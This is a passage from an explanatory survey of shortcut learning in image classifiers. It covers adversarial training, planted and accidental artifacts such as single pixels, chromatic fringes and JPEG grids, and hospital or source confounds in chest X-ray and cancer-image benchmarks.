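E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y)].

For each training update in adversarial training, the program searches for a perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible, usually by taking several small steps along the gradient with respect to the pixels. It then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. A common limit on the perturbation is 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

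Ilyas and colleagues analyse the effect in a simple case where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points and the two clouds have opposite averages. If the patterns vary independently, the best ordinary classifier weights each pattern by μ/σ², where μ is its average strength in the first class and σ² is its variance.

A classifier might use two patterns, a coarse one with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and a faint one with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With either pattern alone, it classifies 84% of images correctly. It gives them weights of 10/100 = 0.1 and 0.5/0.25 = 2, so it is 20 times as sensitive to a change in the faint pattern as to the same change in the coarse one. With both patterns, its accuracy rises to 92%, but an adversary who can move an image by a distance of 1 reduces this to about 50%, no better than guessing.

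Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training replaces each variance with a larger one:

σ_r² = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the strength of the adversary. With 1/λ = 1, the coarse pattern's variance rises from 100 to about 102, which hardly matters. The faint pattern's variance rises from 0.25 to 1.64, so its weight falls from 2 to about 0.3. The table shows the consequence:

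| | Weight of coarse pattern | Weight of faint pattern | Accuracy, no adversary | Accuracy, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.10 | 2.00 | 92% | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 87% | 79% |

The classifier loses 5 points on ordinary images because it makes less use of a pattern that predicts the label. Such a loss isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

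Real networks show a similar drawback. Yin and colleagues compared four ways of training the same type of network on CIFAR-10: ordinary training, adversarial training, training with random noise added to the images, and AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations. The accuracies below, except those for clean images, are averages over five levels of damage.

| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Random noise | AutoAugment |
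|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Grain (shot noise) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% | 88.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 points. This drop may not equal the share of accuracy that the ordinary network owed to non-robust features. The adversarially trained network had a harder task to learn and may also lack some of the ordinary network's robust features. The ordinary network may also have used non-robust features on images that it could have classified without them.

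The effect of adversarial training on performance with damaged images roughly depended on which frequencies the damage affected. The training helped with grain, blur and compression, which mostly affect fine detail, but worsened performance under fog and low contrast, which mostly affect coarse variation. Yin and colleagues conclude that the training had shifted the network's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. They also suggest that this shift is why gradients from adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

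Frequency alone does not fully explain which image corruptions a network tolerates, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average spectrum as fog. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. The noise lacked fog's particular arrangement of waves, and tolerance of the noise did not carry over to fog.

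## Training on images with planted or accidental artifacts

In the experiments with frequencies and perturbations, nobody had planted the cues, so researchers had to work out afterwards what the patterns were. When researchers plant an artifact, they know exactly what it looks like and which class it goes with. They can train a network on the altered images, then remove the artifact from the test images or attach it to the wrong class, and see how the predictions change. They can also retrain the same network without the artifact to see how well it classifies images from the rest of their content. Stojnić and colleagues did this with JPEG settings, and Clark and colleagues with watermarks.

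Planting an artifact in the training images and then testing the network without it gives the most direct evidence that the network depends on it. Removing a planted pixel leaves an ordinary photograph, without the seams or grey areas that make shuffled and masked images hard to interpret. But these experiments only show what a network does when such a cue exists, not how often ordinary image collections contain one. Evidence on that comes from cases in which an artifact got into the training images by accident and someone later removed it.

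### Noise and single pixels tied to a class

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels and added one of three cues to every training image:

- **Speckle.** Each pixel turned black or white with a probability between 3% and 6%, depending on the class.
- **Additive noise.** Each pixel became lighter or darker by a random amount. The amounts covered a range of 8 brightness levels around an average that depended on the class and lay between −50 and 50.
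- **A single pixel.** One pixel out of 50,176 got a new colour. Its position and colour varied a little around values specific to the class.

The program generated a new pattern of speckle for every image, and only the amount of speckle predicted the class, as in the earlier example of owls photographed at night.

They trained a 16-layer VGG network and a 101-layer ResNet, both pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them with the right cue, another class's cue, and no cue. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right cue. When they swapped the speckle or the pixel between classes, it fell to chance or below. Below-chance accuracy means that the network systematically assigned images to the cue's class, so a plane with the horse pixel was classified as a horse. Without any cue, accuracy was close to chance, although the ResNet did somewhat better in the single-pixel test. Common regularisation methods,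 including weight decay, did not change this pattern.

In an earlier version, Malhotra and Bowers (2019, *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*) gave all images of a class exactly the same mask. The networks then scored zero on images with swapped masks.

Simple arithmetic makes the speckle result less surprising. If the ten classes had evenly spaced speckle rates, neighbouring classes would differ by a third of a percentage point, or about 167 altered pixels in an image of 50,176. The number of altered pixels varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 38 to 53, so a count over the whole image would separate the classes quite well, though a small patch would not be enough to identify the class. At the original size of 32×32, the difference is about 3 pixels and the standard deviation is 5 to 8. The same speckle was a much weaker cue in these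 small images, and the original pattern of results returned when Malhotra and colleagues made it stronger.

Oddly, networks trained on images with additive noise did worse on images with no noise than on images with the noise of the wrong class. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks relied on noise being present. However, the noise shifted average brightness by up to 50 levels, while its random part varied by only 4 levels either way. The networks may have learned how light or dark each class was, so this condition is weak evidence about reliance on noise.

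### When the network already knows the objects

To test whether previous learning protects a network, Malhotra and colleagues trained a VGG network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, then continued training with a class-specific pixel in every image. Afterwards, its accuracy was 0% when the pixels were swapped between classes and about chance level when they were absent. A person who has seen many planes would hardly forget what they look like because of a coloured dot, but the network had lost the ability to classify ordinary photographs, rather than just adding the pixel to the cues it already used.

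Learning the objects in other classes did not help either. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. The network classified the seven unaltered classes with nearly 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on the other three fell from nearly 100% with the pixel to below chance without it. Presumably the network had learned to treat the pixel's absence as evidence for an unaltered class.

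A pixel that appears in every image of a class is an unrealistically good cue, so Malhotra and colleagues left it out of some training images and tested the network on photographs without it. With the pixel in 90% of the training images, accuracy on these clean photographs was about 70%, against about 90% for a network trained without planted pixels. Even with the pixel in only 70% of the training images, accuracy did not fully recover. Weight decay, which is supposed to favour more general solutions, made accuracy worse.

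The network could have learned to classify images by the pixel when it was present and by the object otherwise. But the pixel was enough to classify nine out of ten images, so only the remaining tenth did much to train the network to recognize objects.

Malhotra and colleagues also tested a remedy, replacing the first layer of the VGG network with 64 fixed Gabor filters. When the filters' stripes repeated at intervals of at least 4 or 5 pixels, swapping or removing the speckle or the single pixel made almost no difference, though the additive noise still had some effect. However, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from about 95% to about 70%. They argue that this drop shows how much standard CNNs rely on fine detail that people ignore.

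That reading is too strong because the network with Gabor filters also received no colour information and had filters for only one stripe width at a time. The wavelet networks described earlier used fixed filters of many sizes and lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet. As Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge, a planted cue of the right size would also pass through the Gabor filters, and the network would then use it.

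They conclude that standard CNNs have no innate preference for shape. The results are good evidence against a strong preference, but the pixel was the better cue. It predicted the class almost perfectly, while the network reached only about 90% accuracy using the objects, so any procedure that reduces errors on the training images would favour the pixel. A fairer test would use cues that predict the class equally well.

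### Large cues and consistent cues

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested which features a network relies on more, using simple drawings on a black background. They used three shapes, three textures and four colours, and defined each class by a pair of these features. Suppose one class always shows a plus sign and a red circle, and another always shows a triangle and a blue circle. Either feature is enough to recognise its class. After training, the class the network assigns to an image with a plus sign and a blue circle shows which of the two features has more influence.

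Ten features make 45 pairs. Wolff and Wolff treated each pair as a class and divided the pairs into nine training sets of five, so that each feature appeared once in every set. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each set and tested every network on all 45 pairs.

The networks were biased toward whichever feature covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the largest features and enlarged the smallest, the ranking reversed. When the features were the same size, the networks showed no clear bias toward shape, texture or colour.

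Anything that made a feature less dependable lowered the preference for it roughly in a straight line. Wolff and Wolff showed this for the blue circle by varying its hue from image to image, by shifting its colour towards that of the green circle, and by leaving it out of some images of its class. They summarise their findings as

preference = signal − noise,

where signal is the number of pixels and noise combines variation within the class, overlap with other features, and absence from some images. The formula has no weights, so it can't predict which feature will win when one is larger and the other more consistent.

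*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argues that networks often ignore changes that matter to the task, partly because of the usual training loss. In one of its experiments, as Wolff and Wolff describe it, every training image of a handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed the class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 13% when the pixel was missing, even though the digit, which covers far more pixels, was still there.

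Wolff and Wolff suspected that the network relied on the pixel instead of the digits because people write digits in many ways, while the pixel is always the same. They repeated the experiment using only the training digits whose representations in a trained network were closest to their class average. With the closest 5%, the new network recognized ordinary test digits fairly well without the pixel. As the training digits became more uniform, the network also did worse on images that contained only the pixel. At intermediate levels of variety, it did well when both cues were present but not with either one alone. So a network can rely on a tiny cue over a large one if the tiny cue is consistent enough, and making the large cue more consistent can reverse this.

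Burgert and colleagues had objected that in images like the cat with elephant skin, the texture covers the background as well as the object. Wolff and Wolff removed the texture from the background and tested an ordinary ResNet50. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size, which cuts its textured area to a quarter but its outline only to a half. The network itself hadn't changed, so the original score partly measured how much texture the test images contained. The smaller objects were harder to recognise, though, and the share of answers that matched either cue fell from 65.8% to 57.1%.

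### Colour fringes that gave away the position

Researchers planted the cue in the experiments above, but Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) came across one by accident in the work reported in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*.

Doersch and colleagues wanted a network to learn about objects without labels. They gave it two patches from the same photograph, each 96 pixels wide, and trained it to predict in which of eight directions the second patch lay from the first. Placing a cat's ear relative to its eye should require learning something about cats. They expected the network to use easier clues, such as lines that run from one patch into the next, so they left a gap of half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

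The network found another clue anyway. A search for patches that it represented similarly returned some that showed unrelated things but came from the same part of their photographs. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, so one colour channel, usually green, comes out slightly smaller than the others.

If the green channel is 0.1% smaller than the red and blue channels, an edge 1,000 pixels to the right of the centre lies one pixel further left in green, which leaves a thin coloured fringe. On the left side of the photograph, green shifts to the right. The direction of the shift shows which way the centre lies, and its size shows how far away it is. A network that can locate both patches this way can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

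To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict where in an image a single patch came from. On the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the colour difference between green and magenta (red plus blue) from every pixel, the error rose to 0.321. The network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, although people could hardly see the change in the patches.

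The removal works by subtracting the part of each colour that lies along the direction a = (−1, 2, −1) in red, green and blue. For a slightly green pixel (100, 130, 100), that part is

(−1×100 + 2×130 − 1×100) / 6 = 10 times a,

where 6 is the sum of the squares in a. Subtracting (−10, 20, −10) gives (110, 110, 110), a neutral grey. A pixel such as (120, 100, 80) has no green-magenta part and stays as it is, so the network keeps some colour. Doersch and colleagues also tried replacing two of the three colour channels with faint noise, chosen at random for each patch, which worked about as well.

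Later experiments support their explanation. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, trained a network to predict which of 16 parts of a photograph a patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. They then widened the fringes in the test photographs by shrinking the green channel a little further, and accuracy clearly rose. This should not have helped a network that used only the contents of the patches. The network's confidence was highest on patches with many edges, where fringes show up, and lowest on smooth or blurry ones.

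The remedies remove some useful information because real objects have colours too. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes the same shortcut in a task where a network compares tiles of a photograph with a shrunken copy of the whole. Using grey images two thirds of the time reduced the problem without removing it, but using only grey images made the learned features less useful for other tasks. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes blurring the colour while keeping the brightness sharp, which hides thin fringes but leaves larger patches of colour visible.

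### A JPEG grid that turns with the picture

The most complete investigation of an accidental artifact concerns networks that straighten photographs. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks to predict how many degrees a picture had been rotated. A program can easily make training images for this task by rotating each upright photograph by a random angle and cropping out the black corners, which would reveal the angle.

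But the photographs are JPEG files, and decoding them leaves a faint grid of 8×8-pixel blocks. When the program rotates a photograph, the grid rotates with it. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so its tilt gives the angle only up to a multiple of 90°. A grid tilted by 20° could mean a rotation of 20°, 110°, 200° or 290°. The network needs what the photograph shows only to choose among these four, for example by finding the sky.

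ORTUS AI, a developer of similar software, first reported that a network Woehrer had released became much less accurate when the test images were saved again as JPEG files, and suggested the grid as the cause. Woehrer confirmed the problem in several networks. MambaOut Base, trained on about 117,000 photographs from the COCO collection, had an average error of 2.84° on freshly rotated images and 24.45° after the images were saved once at JPEG quality 90. The error of ConvNeXt V2 Base, a CNN, rose from 2.97° to 24.13°.

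Saving a rotated picture adds a new, upright grid that largely overwrites the old one. A network that relies on the new grid will predict a multiple of 90°, and about three quarters of MambaOut's predictions fell within 2° of one. If a network always predicted the nearest multiple, it would be wrong by 0° to 45°, or 22.5° on average, which is close to the measured error.

Saving an image changes more than its grid, so Woehrer ran two further tests. One used pictures of pure noise, which have no up or down. Woehrer saved them as JPEG files, rotated them and gave them to MambaOut, then counted how many predictions were within 5° of the true angle, treating angles that differ by a multiple of 90° as the same. Random guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time, because that range covers 10 of every 90 degrees.

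| Grid in the noise picture | Predictions within 5° |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 42.1% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 78.1% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 96.1% |

Predictions improve at lower quality, which leaves a stronger grid. The pictures contained no objects, so this shows that the network can use the grid, but not that it does so on photographs.

The other test therefore made the grid and the scene indicate different angles. Woehrer blurred test photographs to remove their own grid, then added a new one tilted by 20° relative to the scene. If the scene was rotated by 200°, for instance, the new grid matched a rotation of 40°, 130°, 220° or 310°. Two networks followed the grid on 97% of the images and chose the correct quarter of the circle on about 90%, so in this example they would typically have answered 220°. The networks had learned both cues, and used the scene for the rough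 direction and the grid for the exact angle.

### Why a faint trace is enough

The grid is too faint for a network to detect reliably at any one point in a photograph, but it repeats across the whole image, so a network can combine evidence from many points.

Take an upright image of 224×224 pixels. It has 28 blocks across, with 27 vertical boundaries between them, and each boundary is 224 pixels long. That makes 27 × 224 = 6,048 places where a pixel in one block touches a pixel in the next. Suppose the grid adds a step of 0.5 grey levels at each of them, while the ordinary differences between neighbouring pixels vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10. At a single place, the step is only a twentieth of the usual variation. If the places are independent, the average over all of them has a standard error of

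10 / √6,048 ≈ 0.129,

and 0.5 / 0.129 ≈ 3.9. The average step therefore lies 3.9 standard errors above zero, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 images. In a CIFAR-10 image of 32×32 pixels, there are only 3 × 32 = 96 such places, and the same step would lie half a standard error above zero.

In real photographs, neighbouring pixels along a boundary tend to resemble each other, so the places aren't fully independent. If only a quarter of them counted, the figure would drop to 1.9. The steps also go up at some boundaries and down at others, so a network has to measure their size rather than add them up directly. But the horizontal boundaries double the number of places, and training can combine evidence from thousands of images when it adjusts a filter.

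A CNN is well suited to this kind of averaging because it applies the same filter at every position, which is also how it can find an ear anywhere in a picture. The networks in Woehrer's study then average each final feature map over the whole image before they predict the angle, so they can detect a signal that is too weak to see at any single position.

### Why some networks ignored the grid

Every rotated photograph contained the grid, but only some networks came to rely on it. Whether they did depended mainly on how they had to output the angle. Some assigned a probability to each of 360 bins, one per degree. Others used regression, predicting a few continuous numbers from which a formula recovers the angle, such as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of an arrow.

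On about 83,000 COCO photographs, re-saving the test images added 4.5° to 20.3° to the error of the networks that sorted angles into bins, but only 0.2° to 1.2° to that of the successful kinds of regression. Woehrer also trained three networks to predict the angle as a single number. Re-saving barely changed their error, but two of the three had hardly learned the task.

Woehrer's likely explanation is that bins reward precision more than arrows do. Suppose a network can use the scene to narrow the angle to a ten-degree range. With bins, it gives each of the ten degrees a probability of 0.1, and its loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If the grid then identifies the exact degree, the loss falls to zero. Guessing uniformly among all 360 degrees would give a loss of ln 360 = 5.89, so the grid accounts for about 39% of the possible reduction. With an arrow, the network can point to the middle of the range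 and be off by 2.5° on average, which puts the tip of an arrow of length 1 about 0.04 from its correct position. A random guess is off by 1.27 on average, so the grid accounts for only about 3% of the possible reduction.

This calculation applies to the simplest bins, which give credit only for the correct degree. Two other versions also gave credit for nearby degrees, which should reduce the advantage of the grid, but the networks trained with them still learned the grid. The final layers also differed in design between the two families, so the form of the answer may not fully explain the results.

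Networks trained on a smaller collection of 1,474 photographs, also stored as JPEG files, were largely unaffected too. Woehrer tested the best run for each of 96 combinations of network and answer format, and none lost accuracy sharply when the test images were saved again. With bins, the average error rose by 0.1° to 0.3°, and the largest increase was 1.1°. On pictures of pure noise with a quality-90 grid, the networks did no better than guessing on average.

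It is less clear why networks trained on the smaller collection didn't come to depend on the grid. Woehrer retrained two of them with a stronger grid and they still didn't depend on it, so a weak grid isn't the reason, at least for those two. The number of training steps may matter. Based on the reported batch size and training lengths, one type of network made roughly 5,000 updates on the small collection and 300,000 on COCO, so a faint pattern had far less opportunity to build up in the filters. The small collection also consists of scenes that clearly show which way is up. Networks already reached errors of 1° to 2° from such scenes, so using the grid could improve their accuracy only a little.

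### Saving the training images again

To remedy this, Woehrer rotated and cropped each training image, then saved it again at a random JPEG quality between 40 and 90. This added an upright grid on top of whatever remained of the tilted one. The upright grid looks the same however the image was rotated, so it can't help the network predict the angle. Woehrer also varied the method the program used to calculate the rotated pixels, which can leave traces too.

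The table gives the average errors of ConvNeXt V2 Base on COCO, with one training run per entry.

| Form of the answer | Ordinary training, test images not saved again | Ordinary training, test images saved again | Training images saved again, test images saved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (three cosine values) | 4.88° | 5.14° | 4.80° |
| Bins, only the correct degree counts | 3.35° | 19.39° | 4.91° |
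| Bins, narrow range of credit | 4.28° | 19.73° | 3.60° |
| Bins, wide range of credit | 3.13° | 23.45° | 3.52° |

An ordinary test on freshly rotated images would have shown only the first column of errors, where every network with bins looks better than regression. The ranking reverses in the second column. In the third, the best networks with bins are ahead again, now without needing the tilted grid. The grid had hidden what these networks could learn from the scenes, because they didn't have to learn to extract a precise angle from the picture when the grid supplied it.

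Woehrer checked whether the retrained networks still used the old grid by testing them on photographs with and without a tilted grid, saving both versions again at the end. Adding the grid changed the share of predictions within 2° of the truth by between −1.3 and +0.6 percentage points. For two networks with ordinary training, tested without the final save, it had raised that share by 23 and 29 points. When the grid and the scene disagreed, at most 6% of the retrained networks' predictions followed the grid, excluding networks that predicted the angle as a single number.

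The remedy may not have removed every trace. Two of the retrained networks still did better than expected on pictures of pure noise, and Woehrer could not find out what they were responding to. Both were also unusually precise on photographs. Woehrer also did not test any of the networks on photographs taken with a tilted camera, where the JPEG grid is upright and only the scene is at an angle.

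## Artifacts in medical images, benchmarks and pretrained models

The tilted JPEG grid got into Woehrer's training images by accident, but Woehrer controlled the program that rotated the images and could add or remove the grid. People who work with hospital scans or downloaded photographs rarely have that control. They have to work out afterwards what else differs between the classes and whether the network uses it.

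### Horses with a source tag

PASCAL VOC, a benchmark for recognising everyday objects, consists of photographs from the website Flickr. Many of its horse pictures carried a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses by this watermark. Without the watermark, it no longer classified the pictures as horses, and pasting the watermark onto a picture of a car changed the classification to "horse".

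Clever Hans was a horse that became famous around 1900 because it seemed to count, but it was actually responding to the people around it. A classifier that uses the tag similarly passes ordinary tests, because the test photographs also come from Flickr.

This classifier used hand-designed descriptors, like the systems that AlexNet beat in 2012, rather than a CNN. This kind of mistake therefore doesn't require learned filters. Any method can make it if the tag and the label are correlated in the training images.

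### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained DenseNet-121, a deep CNN, to detect signs of pneumonia. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

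| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as a network trained only there. Its higher score on the combined images came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

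A rough calculation shows why this rule does so well. About 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we randomly pick one image with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time, and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule is no better than chance. The expected share of pairs ranked correctly is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

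A CNN trained to identify the hospital where an image was taken was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the token didn't seem to be necessary. Zech and colleagues divided the final feature maps into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This slightly overstates how informative each region is on its own, because a region's response in a deep layer also depends on the surrounding parts of the image, which may include the token.

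Even images from one hospital can contain clues to the department where they were taken. At Mount Sinai, a CNN separated 6,254 bedside X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8%), so the department also helped predict the diagnosis.

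None of this proves that the pneumonia network used which hospital an image came from to make its predictions. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and the sets differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
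|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital was linked to the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it had trained on. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict the diagnosis, because the researchers had changed the strength of the link themselves. The drop in performance at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unbalanced set (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest AUC of the three networks at Indiana.

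Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows heatmaps for individual patients. The network correctly ranked one patient's X-ray among the 2.5% most likely to show pneumonia. According to the heatmap, however, parts of the affected lung counted as evidence against pneumonia, and the main evidence for it came from the lower edges of the image. Because heatmaps have the limits described earlier, this example only suggests that the network used a shortcut.

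### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

In 2020, several groups reported CNNs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to find out what it had learned. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH.

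Because every training image with COVID-19 comes from the online collection and every one without it comes from NIH, any difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. Adding more images split the same way wouldn't help. Some methods try to make a network's responses the same for every source, but here they would also remove the difference between patients with and without COVID-19.

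DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They also trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. Its AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on the first collection. The Spanish positives and negatives still differed in source, because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were taken in different years.

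DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks had the same problem, so network size wasn't the cause. The published figures might have shown more obvious cases of the disease than the Spanish X-rays, but the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then used saliency maps to look for the cues the classifiers relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. They also trained a pair of generator networks to turn negative X-rays into ones that pass for positive, and the reverse. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Together, these changes were usually enough to reverse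 the classifiers' labels, but the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

To separate the cues, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.7% for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the probability, from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%.

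These edits are convincing evidence that the markers and the patient's position influenced the network. DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that only a minority of its performance came from signs of the disease. Their evidence suggests this, but edits to a few images can't show how much each cue contributes to the AUC.

### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

A network can do worse at a new hospital without having learned a shortcut. The patients may be less ill there, or the labels may mean something different. At Mount Sinai, for example, a program that read radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

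Performance can also fall between two sets of patients from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC was 0.76 on its first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set, collected over a longer period. The two AUCs don't show why performance fell, but the drop of 0.09 is larger than either of the drops that Zech and colleagues found between NIH and Mount Sinai.

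A network can also rely on a shortcut and still be accurate at other hospitals. Hospitals everywhere take bedside X-rays of patients who are too ill to travel to the machine. A network that recognises these X-rays and rates the patients as more likely to have pneumonia would therefore pass a test at another hospital, but it would be of little use to a doctor who already knows that the patient is very ill. Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of this condition show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

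A field study without an intervention can show that accuracy differs between hospitals and that an image contains information about where it came from, but not that the diagnosis depends on this information. To show that, researchers have to change the cue and leave the rest of the image alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did, or change how often the cue and the disease occur together in training, as Zech did with five sets of patients.

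Another kind of intervention trains the network not to rely on a suspected cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for view position, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. The classifier trained this way predicted pneumonia better at outside hospitals than a standard one. This suggests that using view position had hurt the standard classifier's performance, though it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

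*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identifies contrast and sharpness as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Both depend on the machine and its settings. They affect the whole image, so they are harder to remove than a marker, which a black rectangle can cover.

### Cancer diagnosis from tiny crops

If a network can diagnose cancer from a part of the image that shows no tumour, something else in the image must predict the label. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 13 collections of cancer images. They cut a 20×20-pixel square from each corner and the centre of every image, then trained four kinds of CNN on the squares from one position at a time. Accuracy reached 93%, and they conclude that such benchmarks may not measure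 a network's ability to identify cancer.

The paper compares these scores with 50%, the score expected from guessing by coin toss. But most of the collections contain many more images of one class than of the other, and a network that always chooses the larger class gets a score equal to that class's share of the images. The right-hand column below is a separate calculation, not taken from the paper, and is based mainly on the class counts published with the collections.

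| Collection | Reported accuracy on crops | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 73.08% for VGG16 at every corner | 114/156 = 73.08% |
| ISIC-2016 (skin) | 80.21% for VGG16 at every position | 304/379 = 80.21% |
| ISIC-2017 (skin) | 80.5% for VGG16 at every position | 483/600 = 80.5% |
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 93.42% for all four networks at every corner | about 93.5% |
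| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 82.0% to 90.1% | about 81.4% |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | up to 88% | 68% to 69% |
| IDC (breast tissue) | at least about 85% | 71.6% |

The scores in the first four rows are almost exactly what giving the same answer for every image would produce. Different corners and different networks would be unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places if the networks were detecting anything in the images. The best result for BreastMNIST crops was 75.64%, or 118 correct out of 156, which is four more than a constant answer gets and within the range of chance.

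The figure for DermaMNIST has to be inferred. In a later experiment with classes of equal size, Okonoda and colleagues used 458 images per class. If those were all the cancer images available for training, they made up 6.5% of the collection's 7,007 training images, and a model that always answered "no cancer" would be right for the other 93.5%.

This also explains an odd result for ISIC-2017, where VGG16 did slightly better on the crops than on whole images. It classified 479 of the 600 whole images correctly (79.83%), four fewer than it would have by giving the same answer every time. A network that detected some cancers but raised a few more false alarms than that would get this score, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

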